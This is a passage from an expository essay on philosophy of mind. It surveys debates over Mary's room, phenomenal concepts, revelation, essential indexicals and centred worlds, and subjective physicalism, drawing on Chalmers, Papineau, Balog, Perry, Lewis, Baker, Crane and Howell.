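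Chalmers offers a "master argument" against every version of this defence. Suppose a physicalist says that phenomenal concepts have some special feature, such as containing the experiences they refer to. The feature must explain why we know what we do about experience, and it must itself have a physical explanation, or the physicalist has only replaced one mystery with another. To argue that no feature can meet both conditions, Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves that lack the proposed feature.

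- If we can conceive of such duplicates, physics does not explain why we have the feature. We would need something more than the physical facts to explain it, just as we seem to need something more to explain why we are conscious.
- If we cannot conceive of them, zombies must have the feature too. But zombies do not know what we know about experience, so the feature does not explain our knowledge.

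The master argument assumes only that one set of facts does not fully explain another if we can conceive of the first without the second. Most a posteriori physicalists accept this about consciousness, which is why they agree that there is an explanatory gap. The argument does not assume that whatever is conceivable is possible.

Much depends on what zombies know. Chalmers imagines a zombie version of Mary who leaves her own black-and-white room. She can then sort red things from green ones, and perhaps think "I am in this state now". But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she seems to have nothing more to learn. He also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how they function. The one who says no seems to be right, although the same answer would be wrong in our world.

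He suggests looking at accounts like Papineau's as an engineer would. Someone who built a system whose thoughts contained its own inner states might expect it to be able to think "I am in that state". But if she replaced the state with a different one that did the same job, she would have no reason to expect the system to know anything different. A purely physical account does not seem to explain how Ana knows what her pain is like. If the account adds that the state inside her thought is a *felt* state, it may explain her knowledge, but it then assumes what physics was supposed to explain.

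### Papineau's and Balog's replies

Papineau accepts both halves of the dilemma and denies that either harms physicalism. A phenomenal concept uses an experience, and since we can think about experiences in two ways, we can also think about phenomenal concepts in two ways. If we think of the experience by how it feels, we can conceive of physical duplicates who lack the concept. Papineau explains this gap between physics and phenomenal concepts the same way he explained the original gap, by pointing out that only one of the two thoughts contains an experience. Chalmers had warned that repeating the explanation would lead to a regress or a circle, but Papineau sees no harm in repeating it whenever the question comes up again.

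If we instead think about phenomenal concepts in terms of what they do, then zombies have them, and Papineau says that Zombie Mary does learn something. She gains a new concept of one of her inner states, cannot connect it by reasoning to what she has read, and comes to suspect that her books left something out. Papineau also holds that a real physical duplicate of Mary would be conscious, so zombies are impossible and physicalists do not have to say what a conscious person has that a zombie would lack. This is his answer to the objection that Zombie Mary still lacks what matters because she has no consciousness to know about.

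Papineau has more trouble with an imagined silicon creature whose parts are organised like Ana's neurons and do the same jobs. Such a creature may well be possible, and if pain is a specifically biological state, it is never in pain. Papineau accepts that its concepts would relate it to its silicon states just as ours relate us to our experiences. Philosophers among such creatures could even say, correctly, that humans lack a kind of state that silicon creatures have.

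This is hard to believe. If the creature feels nothing, Ana seems to know something about her state that it could not know about any of its own. Papineau thinks only people still in the grip of dualism will make this objection. He also leans towards functionalism, on which the silicon creature would be in pain. A type identity theorist who thinks pain is a kind of neural state cannot say the creature is in pain, and has to accept the uncomfortable result.

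Balog concedes more to Chalmers. She agrees that a purely physical description of phenomenal concepts does not explain what we know about experience, and that physics does not explain why we have these concepts if we describe them in phenomenal terms. But she thinks both descriptions may be of the same fact. Physics explains this fact when we describe it physically, and the fact explains our knowledge of experience when we describe it in phenomenal terms.

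A case from fiction shows how this could happen. Suppose a newspaper's rota explains why Clark Kent was at a bridge at noon, and Superman's presence there explains why the bridge did not collapse. Lois Lane does not know that Kent is Superman, so she cannot see that the rota helps explain why the bridge is still standing. Once somebody tells her who Kent is, she can see it. But if somebody tells Ana that her pain is a brain state, she is no closer to seeing why that state hurts. Balog expects this difference because, on her account, Ana's grasp of how pain feels does not depend on information about what causes pain or what pain does, so more such information will not help.

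Balog calls the dispute between physicalists and dualists a stalemate. Physicalists can answer the dualist's arguments if they assume that a purely physical world with consciousness is conceivable, and dualists can answer the physicalist's if they assume that this sort of explanatory gap always indicates a gap in the world. Neither side can defend its assumption without begging the question against the other. She thinks that if anything can break the stalemate, it will be a comparison of the two views as wholes, including how simple they are and how well they account for the effects of experience on behaviour.

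Chalmers and Balog disagree less than they may appear to. Chalmers thinks the master argument shows that phenomenal concepts give us no reason to favour physicalism, but he does not present it as a proof that physicalism is false. He says a physicalist's most reasonable response is to admit that physics does not explain the concepts, and Balog admits this. She still seems right that the concepts help physicalists in one way, by offering a consistent account of how zombies could be conceivable yet impossible. But a theory of concepts will not give people who doubt that pain is physical a reason to change their minds. They would need a different reason, such as the argument that Ana's arm moves because of physical causes.

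### Does having a pain reveal what pain is?

On Loar's and Balog's accounts, Ana is in very direct contact with her pain, which invites the objection that she ought to be able to tell what the pain is. "Revelation" is the claim that having an experience discloses its nature to the person who has it. Mark Johnston introduced the name in 1992 in a discussion of colour, but Bertrand Russell had arguably held a similar view eighty years earlier.

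In 1995 David Lewis argued that revelation is part of our everyday conception of the mind and that materialists must reject it. We ordinarily suppose that we know exactly what the qualities of our experiences are. But if those qualities are physical, we hardly ever know this, for as he put it, "Making discoveries in neurophysiology is not so easy!" Cortesi, in *The argument from revelation against physicalism*, quotes the passage and develops it into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

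1. Someone who has a pain, and thinks about it in terms of how it feels, grasps at least part of its nature.
2. If physicalism is true, the physical sciences could in principle capture the nature of pain completely.
3. Someone who thinks about a pain both by how it feels and as a physical process cannot tell, from this alone, that she is thinking about one thing.
4. If she had grasped the nature of one thing in both ways, she could tell.
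5. Physicalism is therefore false.

Cortesi thinks that Kripke's, Jackson's and Chalmers's arguments all reduce to this one, so that physicalists can answer them only by denying revelation. Lewis denied it, and Stoljar and Robert Stalnaker have also treated it as incompatible with physicalism. A physicalist who denies revelation can say that Ana knows her pain well enough to recognise it and want it to stop, much as people knew water well enough to drink it before anyone knew it contained hydrogen.

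Other physicalists hold that a person can grasp the nature of one thing in two ways that no reasoning connects. Cortesi doubts this. Balog takes a more qualified position, because she thinks talk of revealing a thing's nature is ambiguous. Ana's pain is present in her thought, and in that sense she is very close to it. But her thought does not analyse the pain, so she does not learn from it what the pain consists in. Balog suggests that physicalists should say that an experience is present in thought, instead of saying that the thinker grasps its essence.

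This distinction weakens the argument considerably. A believer in revelation will object that there is nothing more to a pain, unlike a glass of water, than what Ana feels. But this implies that she could not be directly aware of a feeling without knowing what it consists in, which is a much stronger claim than that the feeling is present to her or essential to pain. She can't establish the stronger claim just by attending to the pain in her arm.

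In *Revelation and Physicalism*, Trogdon concludes that the direct argument fails but that revelation may still undermine the phenomenal concept strategy. The strategy is more vulnerable to revelation than physicalism in general is. Its supporters explain Mary's new knowledge by saying that her concept puts her in direct contact with the experience. The more direct they take this contact to be, the more surprising it is that she cannot tell that the experience is physical.

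Some physicalists would prefer to do without phenomenal concepts. Tartaglia, in *Conceptualizing physical consciousness*, argues that they misrepresent conscious states and are appropriate only to dualism. He thinks physicalists should try to develop better concepts instead of explaining how phenomenal concepts could refer to something physical.

### Is Mary's case an ordinary puzzle about names?

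According to Kammerer, in *Conscious Experiences as Ultimate Seemings*, most versions of the strategy treat phenomenal concepts as unlike any other kind of concept. In December 2025, Elisabetta Sassarini argued in *Is the Knowledge Argument a Frege Puzzle?* that the impression that Mary learns something may have a much more ordinary source. The puzzle in the title, which the German logician Gottlob Frege discussed in 1892, is how Jane can know that Hesperus outshines the other planets at dusk without knowing this about Phosphorus, when both names stand for Venus.

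Sassarini divides Mary's story into three stages. In her room, Mary knows which physical property makes up what it is like to see red, and she calls it "ph-red". She then leaves and sees something red, but nobody tells her what colour it is, and she invents the word "wow" for what the experience is like. Later, someone tells her that the experience was of red and that wow is ph-red. If the identity theory is right, "wow" and "ph-red" are two names for one property, so Mary is in the same position as Jane when Jane hears that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

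Whether either of them learns anything depends on what it takes for a sentence such as "Jane knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus" to be true. Philosophers of language have given three main answers:

- Frege's followers say that what a person knows is a proposition, and that propositions differ when people think of the same thing in different ways. Mary and Jane each learn a new proposition about an old fact.
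- Contextualists say that the proposition is the same, but that we can truly describe someone as knowing it only if she thinks of it in the way that matters in the context. Mary and Jane gain new knowledge of an old proposition.
- Nathan Salmon and Timothy Williamson say that the way a person thinks of the proposition makes no difference. Jane knew all along that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and Mary knew in her room that seeing red is wow.

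Sassarini does not choose between these answers. She argues that each treats Mary and Jane alike, and that nothing so far suggests Mary's case depends on anything special about consciousness. If she is right, the impression that Mary learns something is no better evidence for a non-physical property than the impression that Jane learns something is for a second planet.

Sassarini argues that when Mary first sees red, before anyone has told her anything, she is already in a position to know a proposition. To know where the keys are is to know, of some place, that they are there. Likewise, to know what it is like to see red is to know, of some quality, that seeing red is like that. Italian and German have separate verbs for knowing a fact and for being acquainted with a person or thing, and speakers use the verb for facts when they talk about knowing what an experience is like. This is evidence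 against Conee's view that Mary gains only acquaintance, and against Lewis's view that she gains only abilities. Even an ability to imagine red may involve a proposition that she already knew from her books, that being in a certain brain state is a way of imagining red. She did not yet know it in the practical way that would have enabled her to imagine red.

A more serious objection is that Jane's discovery about the world has no counterpart in Mary's case. Jane learns that the same planet is the brightest in both the morning and the evening, so she can rule out a different planet at each time. It is not obvious what Mary can rule out, since an experience of red could not have felt any other way. Sassarini answers that Mary does learn something that might have been false, for example that the colour people call "red" gives them the kind of experience she had when she left her room. This would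 have been false if someone had shown her a green object instead.

This looks trivial, but what people learn in ordinary cases can be equally trivial. Someone who overhears a conversation about James, and later one about Jimmy, may discover that they are the same man. She may learn only that the man called "James" is also called "Jimmy".

Most people, however, think Mary's discovery is not trivial. Tye, Levine and others have pressed this point against physicalists. If Mary's new way of thinking involves a new property, physicalism seems to be false, and if it doesn't, her knowledge seems not substantial enough. Sassarini asks what critics mean by calling her knowledge "substantial". They may mean that she could rationally accept her old belief while doubting the new one, but two ways of thinking about the same fact are enough to explain that. If they mean that she learns a new fact, they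 are assuming what they need to prove.

Sassarini's positive explanation is that Mary is now acquainted with the property. Conee treated acquaintance as something Mary gains instead of knowledge of a fact, but for Sassarini it is a *way* of knowing a fact. Mary's way of knowing the fact, by having the experience, is rich, but the content of what she knows is not. Since an experience is not a concept, Sassarini does not think her view has to be a version of the phenomenal concept strategy.

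If she is right, the mere impression that Mary learns something does not show that she learns a new fact. But she argues within a physicalist framework, assuming that "wow" and "ph-red" name one property, and does not try to persuade a dualist of this. She also leaves open what acquaintance is. Chalmers had given acquaintance as an example of something that might explain why Mary learns more than Zombie Mary, but that nobody would expect from the structure of the brain. The comparison with names helps to explain how two ways of knowing one property could look like knowledge of two properties, but not how being in a brain state could be a way of knowing about that state.

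Sassarini also considers the objection that if pain is a physical property, Ben might seem to be acquainted with it already, because he can observe it in Ana's brain. She replies that people can be acquainted with one property in different ways, as when they see a shape and then feel it, and that what they get from each may be very different. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because someone who sees a cube and then feels it can count the same number of corners both times, whereas Ana could match her pain with Ben's readings only by noticing that the two rise and fall together.

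## Knowing who and where one is, 1979 to 2013

Mary lacks knowledge in her room because she has never had a particular experience. People can also lack first-person knowledge when no unfamiliar experience is involved. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the American philosopher John Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry circled the counter. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, so he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

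### Why the shopper stopped

Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. But he looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". He argues that we can't replace "I" in this explanation with another term for the same man. If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have looked in his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. If he had seen himself in a mirror and taken the reflection for another customer, he could have correctly thought "He is making a mess", and he would have pushed his cart faster.

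Perry calls such words essential indexicals. "Now" is another. A professor may know all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but he gets up from his desk only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

Perry believes only in "a common actual world" and thinks that his example gives him no reason to add private facts, which only one person could grasp, though he admits that he has no decisive argument against them. He distinguishes what a person believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Everyone who thinks "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which is why they all look in their carts, but each of them believes something about a different person. The other customers can believe that Perry is making a mess, and they can also be in the state that people express by saying "I am making a mess", but only Perry can believe it of Perry by being in that state.

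Similarly, Ben can believe that Ana is in pain, but only Ana can believe it by thinking "I am in pain". A physicalist has no reason to find this troubling, since it follows from the fact that Ben is not Ana.

### Two gods in one world

Perry in the supermarket didn't know that John Perry was making a mess, which is ordinary information that anyone could have given him. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, described a case in which no such information is missing. Two gods know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Although each knows all this, neither knows which god he is.

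To say what the gods don't know, we need the idea of a centred world, which is a possible world with one individual in it marked. The American philosopher W. V. Quine had suggested marking a point in space and time, and Lewis proposed marking an inhabitant instead. We can also mark a time when it matters, as it does for an insomniac who knows everything about the night except that it is now 3:49.

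Call the gods' world *w*, the god who throws manna *m*, and the god who throws thunderbolts *t*. This one world gives two centred worlds, (*w*, *m*) and (*w*, *t*). An uncentred proposition is a set of worlds and is true at every world in the set. A centred proposition is a set of centred worlds. "I live on the tallest mountain" corresponds to the set of all pairs (*v*, *x*) such that *x* lives on the tallest mountain in *v*. That set contains (*w*, *m*) but not (*w*, *t*).

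| Thought | At (*w*, *m*) | At (*w*, *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| The god on the tallest mountain throws manna | True | True |
| The god on the coldest mountain throws thunderbolts | True | True |
| I live on the tallest mountain | True | False |
| I throw thunderbolts | False | True |

Each god knows that his world is *w*, but for all he knows he could be at either centre. To find out who he is, he has to rule out one of the two pairs of world and centre. An uncentred proposition can't help him do this. Its truth depends only on the world, so it is either true at both pairs or false at both. He already knows every uncentred truth and still can't rule out either pair.

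Lewis considers an objection from philosophers who think that two worlds can be alike except in which individual is which. They might say that there is another world, exactly like *w* except that the gods have changed places, and that what each god doesn't know is which of these two worlds is his. Lewis replies that we can let the gods know this too. A god who knows which world is his still might be living on either of two mountains in it. He even knows the proposition that he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain". But he doesn't know that this is the proposition he would express, because what he would express depends on which god he is.

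This kind of ignorance matters for action. Lewis borrows another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library who has read his own biography without realising it is about him. Suppose Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford and the other at Harvard's Widener Library. The way out is downstairs at Stanford and upstairs at Widener. In a world where both men go down, only one gets out. Lingens therefore can't decide what to do just by considering which world he would like to live in. His beliefs must also distinguish between the two men's positions within the same world.

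### A map without a dot

If the god who throws manna learns who he is, he knows more than before, but he learns nothing new about what *w* is like. The two centred worlds differ only in which inhabitant we mark, and marking someone adds nothing to the world. On this deflationary account, the believer's relation to the world varies, and we don't need an extra fact to explain why.

Lewis compares third-person knowledge to a map. Leaving the railways off a map misrepresents the countryside, but leaving the "location of this map" dot off a portable map does not, even though the traveller can't find out from it where they are. Lewis accepts the complaint that science leaves out a kind of personal knowledge, but he denies that it conflicts with the rest, writing that the two "fit together as nicely as you please."

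This gives physicalists an answer to Nagel's 1965 argument about "I am Thomas Nagel". A complete description of the world would leave him unable to tell which person he was, but physicalists can explain this by noting that people write descriptions for readers in many different positions.

The deflationary account still assumes that (*w*, *m*) and (*w*, *t*) differ only in how we have marked one world. Centred worlds represent what people believe, and using them doesn't by itself establish whether reality has a centre. List uses the same device to represent first-personal facts, which he thinks are real, and someone who agrees with him will reject the assumption. Lewis's example makes it reasonable to do without first-personal facts, because we can explain the gods' ignorance without them, but it does not show that there are none.

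### What Mary learns, according to Perry

If being lost doesn't threaten physicalism, perhaps Mary's ignorance doesn't either. Jenann Ismael suggested in 1999 that the two are alike, and Perry developed this reply in detail in *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness* (2001).

Perry starts with an imaginary party. He has read the philosopher Fred Dretske's books and wants to shake Dretske's hand, but has never met him. At the party he explains Dretske's ideas, not quite accurately, to a stranger, who says that he wrote the book they come from. Perry is embarrassed and holds out his hand.

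Before the stranger spoke, Perry already believed of Dretske that he had written the book. He also believed of the man he could see, who was Dretske, that he was standing there. Both beliefs were about the same man, so combining them did not require anything new to be true of him. Yet Perry plainly learned something from the stranger, and it changed what he did.

Perry introduces reflexive content to describe what he learned. A thought's reflexive content is what must be true of the thought itself for it to be true. We find it by asking what the thought's truth requires if we don't take for granted what its parts refer to. Perry's new belief is true only if the man he sees in the perception attached to that belief wrote the book. His old belief required only that whoever his stored idea of Dretske came from had written the book.

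On Perry's account, a person at a party can have a belief that is true only if a certain perception is of a certain man, without having any belief about perceptions. Conversely, anyone who reads this story knows who Perry's perception had to be of for his belief to be true, but is not in a position to shake Dretske's hand.

In her room, Mary could have read about the feature that experiences of red have in common, under a technical name such as "Q". Perry then distinguishes three beliefs:

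1. In the room, Mary believes "Q is what it is like to see red". This is true only if the feature that her textbook concept comes from is what it is like to see red.
2. When she sees a ripe tomato, she believes "This is what it is like to see red". This is true only if the feature she is attending to is what it is like to see red.
3. She puts the two together and believes "Q is this". This is true only if the feature she is attending to is the one that her textbook concept comes from.

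If Q is a physical feature of the brain, all three beliefs are about that feature, and the second and third require nothing more of it than the first did. The new requirement is that two of Mary's ways of thinking be about the same thing. Her books could have described this connection in advance, but reading about it would not have given her a thought attached to an experience she was having.

Perry argues that the knowledge argument gets its force from what he calls the subject matter assumption, which holds that the content of a belief is only what the belief requires of the things it is about. Anyone who accepts this has to look for a new property to explain what Mary learns, because the old ones were all in her books. Perry thinks we should reject the assumption because it would also prevent us from explaining what he learned at the party.

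The account also covers Mary's knowledge once the tomato is out of sight. She has always believed that her mother's fire engine is red. After her release, she has a memory image of what seeing red is like. Her belief about the fire engine is now true only if the engine's colour causes experiences matching that image. The engine need not be any different from what she thought before.

### What an observer would still not know

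Chalmers (2004), in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, argues that being lost differs in an important way from never having seen red. Suppose a woman knows all the physical facts but not whether she is in the United States or Australia, because each country contains someone just like her. Someone else who knows all the physical facts has no corresponding doubt about her. He knows that one woman is in Australia and the other is in the United States, and he has nothing more to find out about where they are. A third god watching Lewis's two gods would likewise have no doubt about which of them throws the manna.

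Mary's case is different. Before her release, she does not know what it is like for other people to see red. An observer who knew all the physical facts but had never seen red would not know what it is like for them or for Mary either. If Ana forgets who she is, Ben can see at once which person in the building she is. But Ben has never felt pain, and seeing Ana from the next room does not help him know what her pain is like.

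Chalmers also asks us to imagine giving Mary as much locating information as we like. We could add arrows to her complete description of the world to show her which person she is, what time it is, and which of her brain states she is attending to. One arrow would give each of Lewis's gods the knowledge he lacks, but Mary, still in her black-and-white room, wouldn't know what it is like to see red even with all of these arrows.

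Chalmers thinks Perry has misidentified the concept that matters. Suppose Jill shows Jack her favourite shape. Jack can think "Her favourite shape is this", and he can also notice that the shape is a circle. The second thought tells him something about the shape that the first does not. In the same way, Mary can pick out her experience as "this", but she also learns what sort of experience it is. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, Chalmers calls the concept she uses to think of it as that sort of experience a pure phenomenal concept. He imagines a physical duplicate of Mary whose experiences of red and green are swapped. Both women can think "this quality" when they see a tomato, but they learn different things about what tomatoes look like to them. Physicalists will deny that such a duplicate is possible, but they still have to explain why Mary seems to learn so much more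 than which experience she is pointing to.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers allowed that we might have to accept who one is as a basic fact that physics does not explain. But he thought this fact was "thin" compared with the facts about conscious experience, and that accepting it would require a much smaller change to the materialist picture of the world. If Nagel does not know which person he is, he lacks only the knowledge that "I am he", whereas someone who has never experienced colour seems to be missing much more.

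Perry can reply that Mary was not simply ignorant about other people, because her books told her that they have experiences with feature Q. But she couldn't connect Q with an experience of her own, and an observer who has never seen red remains ignorant because he too lacks the experience needed to do this. On this view, Mary's ignorance is more like failing to recognise Dretske, a difficulty that any number of his readers could share, than like being lost. As for thinness, Perry can say, as Sassarini later did, that Mary's experience is rich but the content of what she learns is not.

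Perry responded to Chalmers in print. According to Chalmers, Perry accepted the distinction between "this experience" and a pure phenomenal concept, but still held that Mary's new knowledge lies in the reflexive content of her beliefs. Chalmers wondered whether Perry's reply therefore no longer depended on the comparison with indexicals.

The comparison with recognition survives the objection about observers better than the comparison with being lost does. But it explains how Mary connects two thoughts, whereas Chalmers is asking what she learns from having one of them. When Perry meets Dretske, he sees for the first time what Dretske looks like, but a detailed enough description could have told him that beforehand. It seems that no description could have told Mary what red looks like before she saw it. Perry still has to explain this difference. He could adopt an explanation from Papineau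 or Balog, who hold that a thought about an experience can use or contain the experience itself, but Chalmers's objections to them would then apply to him too.

### Does "I" need special treatment?

Some philosophers doubt that indexicals have any special feature that Perry could apply to Mary. Ruth Millikan had already argued in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) that, to act, people do not generally need to take account of the relation between an indexical and what it stands for, and that the relations to the world they do need to take account of are not generally of this kind. A player catching a ball, for instance, has to adjust to its speed and distance, which neither "I" nor "that" indicates.

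In their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further and denied that indexical thought has any special role in explaining action or knowledge. They pointed out that replacing one name with another can also spoil an explanation. Lois Lane may call for Superman because she believes Superman can save her. We can't explain her call by saying she believes Clark Kent can save her, but nobody concludes that "Superman" is an essential name. On their view, Perry's supermarket example just shows someone failing to realise that two ways of thinking are about the same person.

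Cappelen and Dever also denied that people always need a thought containing "I" in order to act. Suppose François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks. They think this can be enough to explain why he ducks. A bystander with the same beliefs and desires doesn't make François duck, but they say this is because the bystander can't move François's body, not because he lacks a belief that François has.

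But François might have forgotten his own name, in which case he could have all these beliefs and still have no reason to move. Cappelen and Dever can reply that he is thinking about himself in two ways without connecting them, just as Lois does with Superman. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, argue that the cases differ because objective information alone can't solve the puzzle about "I". Lois could learn that Kent is Superman from a complete enough account of the world, but Lewis's gods have such an account and still don't know who they are. Torre and Weber add that people can't share the first-person way of thinking of someone, whereas any number of people can think of Superman as Superman.

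A sceptic can answer that Lewis makes the gods omniscient only in a limited sense. If knowing a proposition is just ruling out possible worlds, the gods automatically know that Hesperus is Phosphorus, since this is true in every world where the planet exists. Ordinary people find that informative, so the sceptic already needs a finer account of what people know, and might hope to apply it to the gods too. But even if we gave the gods every truth expressible with names and descriptions, however finely distinguished, each would presumably still not know which god he was. That seems a good reason to think "I" raises a problem of its own, even if many of the stories about it also involve confusion over names. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, likewise maintained that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he had meant in 1979.

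The dispute about physicalism depends little on whether indexical thought is special. If Cappelen and Dever are right that it isn't, physicalists have nothing special to explain about "I". Perry's account of Mary could still survive, because he describes her problem as a version of Frege's puzzle about identity. If Perry and Lewis are right that indexical thought is special, the explanation lies in how people think about a world they share.

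### Baker's irreducible first-person perspective

Lynne Rudder Baker drew a much stronger conclusion in her article *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, whose title she reused for a 2013 book. A dog has a point of view from which it perceives and acts, but Baker thinks it does not conceive of itself as having one. A person can think "I hope that I won't be late", and so can think of herself as the one who has the hope, without using a name or description to identify herself. Baker calls the capacity for such thoughts the first-person perspective, and thinks all our self-knowledge depends on it.

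For Baker, the first-person perspective is part of what exists, not just a feature of how we talk. It is what makes something a person, so someone who permanently lost it would cease to exist, even if her body remained alive. In her 2013 book, Baker argued that having this perspective is a property irreducible to properties described without the first person, so a complete inventory of the world has to include it.

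Baker did not believe in immaterial souls, and thought the capacity had probably evolved by natural selection. In her view, a body constitutes a person without being identical to her, much as a piece of marble constitutes a statue. When Baker says "I", she refers to the same person others call Lynne Baker, not to a hidden inner object.

Baker made this last point against the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that there are no selves. On his account, a brain constructs a model of the system it belongs to, and the system can't tell by introspection that it is experiencing the content of a model. It therefore seems to itself to be a subject of experience. Metzinger says that someone who thinks about herself as herself refers to the content of this model. Baker replied that such a thinker refers to a person, who is as much a part of the world as the dinosaurs were.

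Baker's reply to Metzinger is attractive, but it makes it harder for her to show that the first-person perspective requires a new kind of property. If "I" and "Lynne Baker" refer to the same person, Perry can explain the difference between the two terms by the state Baker is in when she thinks "I". He agrees that only she can think of Baker in this way.

Baker could answer that the ability to enter such a state is the property she has in mind. A physicalist can accept that people have this ability and that psychologists could not describe it without mentioning thoughts about oneself. Baker had no doubt that something in her brain made her first-person thoughts possible. If the physical facts about people and their surroundings necessitate this ability, it is compatible with physicalism in List's weak sense, even if no science can reduce it to anything else. Baker was arguing mainly against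 the more ambitious view that the natural sciences can account for everything.

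## Physical facts that only the subject can fully know, 2003 to 2024

Physicalists who discuss Mary usually deny that she learns a fact when she first sees red, or say that she only thinks of a fact she already knew in a new way. A smaller group think she does learn a new fact, and that it is physical. Most of them also think the fact is epistemically subjective, meaning that only someone who has had the relevant experience can fully know it. On their view, there is a fact about Ana's pain that Ben doesn't know, and it is as physical as her blood pressure.

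### Facts that no book can teach

The philosopher D. H. Mellor thought people often mistake features of how they represent the world for features of the world itself. For instance, we think of events as past, present or future, but he held that in reality they only have dates. He also thought objective science could state every fact, so he had to reject the knowledge argument. He agreed with Lewis that Mary gains only abilities. In *Subjective facts* (2003), Crane argued instead that there are facts objective science cannot state, and that physicalists have no reason to object to this.

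A book-learning fact, in Crane's sense, is one that a person can learn without having any particular kind of experience or being in any particular position, such as the boiling point of water. What Mary learns when she sees her first ripe tomato is not a book-learning fact. She can now say "Red looks like this", and Crane argues that she then states a truth she did not know before. Her statement could have been false, since somebody might have shown her a tomato painted blue.

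Crane therefore thinks the knowledge argument is sound, but that its conclusion does not mean what Jackson took it to mean. The "physical facts" in the argument are whatever Mary can learn in her room. They include all of physics and psychology, and would include a science of immaterial minds if there were one. That some facts are not physical in this sense means only that no one can learn them from lessons.

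Physicalists now make a claim about what exists, but they did not always do so. Crane points out that in the early 1930s Rudolf Carnap defined physicalism as the thesis that physical language is universal, meaning that every sentence can be translated into it. Mary's discovery would be a serious problem for Carnap's thesis, but few physicalists still hold it. Some may still picture science as reading a Book of the World that contains every fact, an idea Crane traces back to Galileo. Crane thinks no such book could exist, because it could not state what Mary states when she says "Red looks like this".

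Dualists can still get their conclusion from Mary's story if they add an assumption. One such assumption, which the British philosopher Howard Robinson's version of the argument needs, is that physical science can express the *entire* nature of every physical thing. Another is revelation, the claim that having an experience reveals its nature. A physicalist can reject both. Crane is not a physicalist, and claims only that the knowledge argument gives physicalists no reason to abandon their view.

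Crane treats facts as the things people learn and so distinguishes them finely, which lets Mary learn a new fact without encountering any object or property that her books left out. His view is close to Papineau's and Balog's, although he thinks Mary needs only the ordinary word "this" and not a special kind of concept. He first compared Mary to the man who finds his place on the map, but later decided, for much the same reason as Chalmers, that the comparison was too simple.

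### A different target for the knowledge argument

Howell (2007), in *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity*, rewrote Jackson's argument so that it no longer mentions the physical:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything that an objective theory of the world could tell her.
2. When she leaves, she comes to understand something more about the world.
3. No objective theory can therefore give a complete understanding of the world.

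Howell holds that an objective theory of a state must not require anyone to be in that state to understand it fully. If Ben has to feel a burning pain to understand burning pain fully, no objective theory can give him that understanding. An objective theory can still rely on unusual evidence. If only one kind of microscope could detect a certain particle, a theory of the particle would still be objective, because the microscope's output could be presented as sounds as easily as pictures, and no particular experience would be essential.

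Howell also considers the suggestion that experience is simply hard to put into words. Some musicians can read a score and hear the notes in their heads. He imagines people born with a similar gift for neuroscience, for whom reading a description of a brain state produces the corresponding experience. If Ben had this gift, a book about Ana's brain could teach him what her pain is like, but only by making him feel it. The example suggests that "book-learning" is not quite the right name for what Crane has in mind, since what matters is whether the learner has to undergo the experience, not whether a book produces it.

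If the rewritten argument is sound, it refutes any theory, dualist or physicalist, that claims to be both objective and complete. It does not establish whether the world is entirely physical. Howell uses the term "subjective physicalism" for the view that the world is entirely physical but no objective theory can fully convey it.

### Inclusive and exclusive versions

Subjective physicalism has an inclusive and an exclusive version. On the inclusive version, the completed physics that Ben might one day read refers to every property, including the one that Ana knows as pain, but Ben cannot fully grasp that property from its description. On the exclusive version, the completed physics does not include the property. The property is still physical, because it depends on what physics describes, but people can grasp it only by having it. Howell defends the inclusive version in his 2009 paper.

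A dualist will reply with a dilemma. If Mary grasps a new property when she sees red, her books left out a property, and property dualism is true. If she doesn't, there was nothing left for her to grasp. Howell thinks this assumes that we can count properties by counting concepts, so that two concepts that reasoning cannot connect must stand for two properties. Max Black's objection to Smart relied on the same assumption. Howell rejects it because the number of properties in the world should not depend on how people think. We might instead count properties by what they enable things to do. Counting by concepts also adds properties that contribute no effects of their own, because the properties we would count without them already account for every effect.

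Howell says much the same about zombies. A coherent description of a world where nobody is conscious doesn't show that such a world is possible unless every coherent description corresponds to a possible world. He argues that this rule undermines itself. It seems coherent to suppose that the rule is false, so by its own standard it could be false. But such a rule is necessarily true if it is true at all, so if it could be false, it is false.

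Defenders of the rule that whatever is conceivable is possible can answer that only what an ideal reasoner finds coherent counts as conceivable. Howell objects that if an ideal reasoner is by definition never wrong about what is possible, we cannot know that she would find zombies coherent unless we already know that they are possible. If "ideal" means something else, such as making no errors in deduction, defenders must explain why such a reasoner would always be right about possibility. This makes it reasonable to treat conceivability as fallible evidence of possibility, though it doesn't show that zombies are impossible.

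Howell says that Mary comes to grasp a new *aspect* of a property she already knew about, rather than a new property. He explains this with an example from the ancient atomists, who held that atoms have no parts. An atom that takes up space has a front half and a back half, but the atomists could say that these halves, though real, are not parts in the relevant sense because nothing could separate them. We can attend to one half and ignore the other, but we can't have one without the other. Howell thinks that the way pain feels is similarly related to the physical property. A list of the world's properties that includes the physical property would then need no further entry for the feeling, just as a list of atoms needs no further entries for their halves.

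The example shows how one thing can have two inseparable aspects, but not how a complete description could leave one of them hidden. Anyone who knows the size and shape of an atom can work out that it has a front half, but Ben can't work out how pain feels from even a complete neural description.

Howell admits that he cannot fully explain why some physical states have aspects that only someone in those states can grasp. He doesn't think phenomenal concepts explain it, because pain already feels like something to a person before she forms any concept of it. He adds that dualists cannot explain why only some brain states come with experiences. He suggests that readers who insist aspects are properties adopt the exclusive version of his view, and he concedes that little would then separate the two versions.

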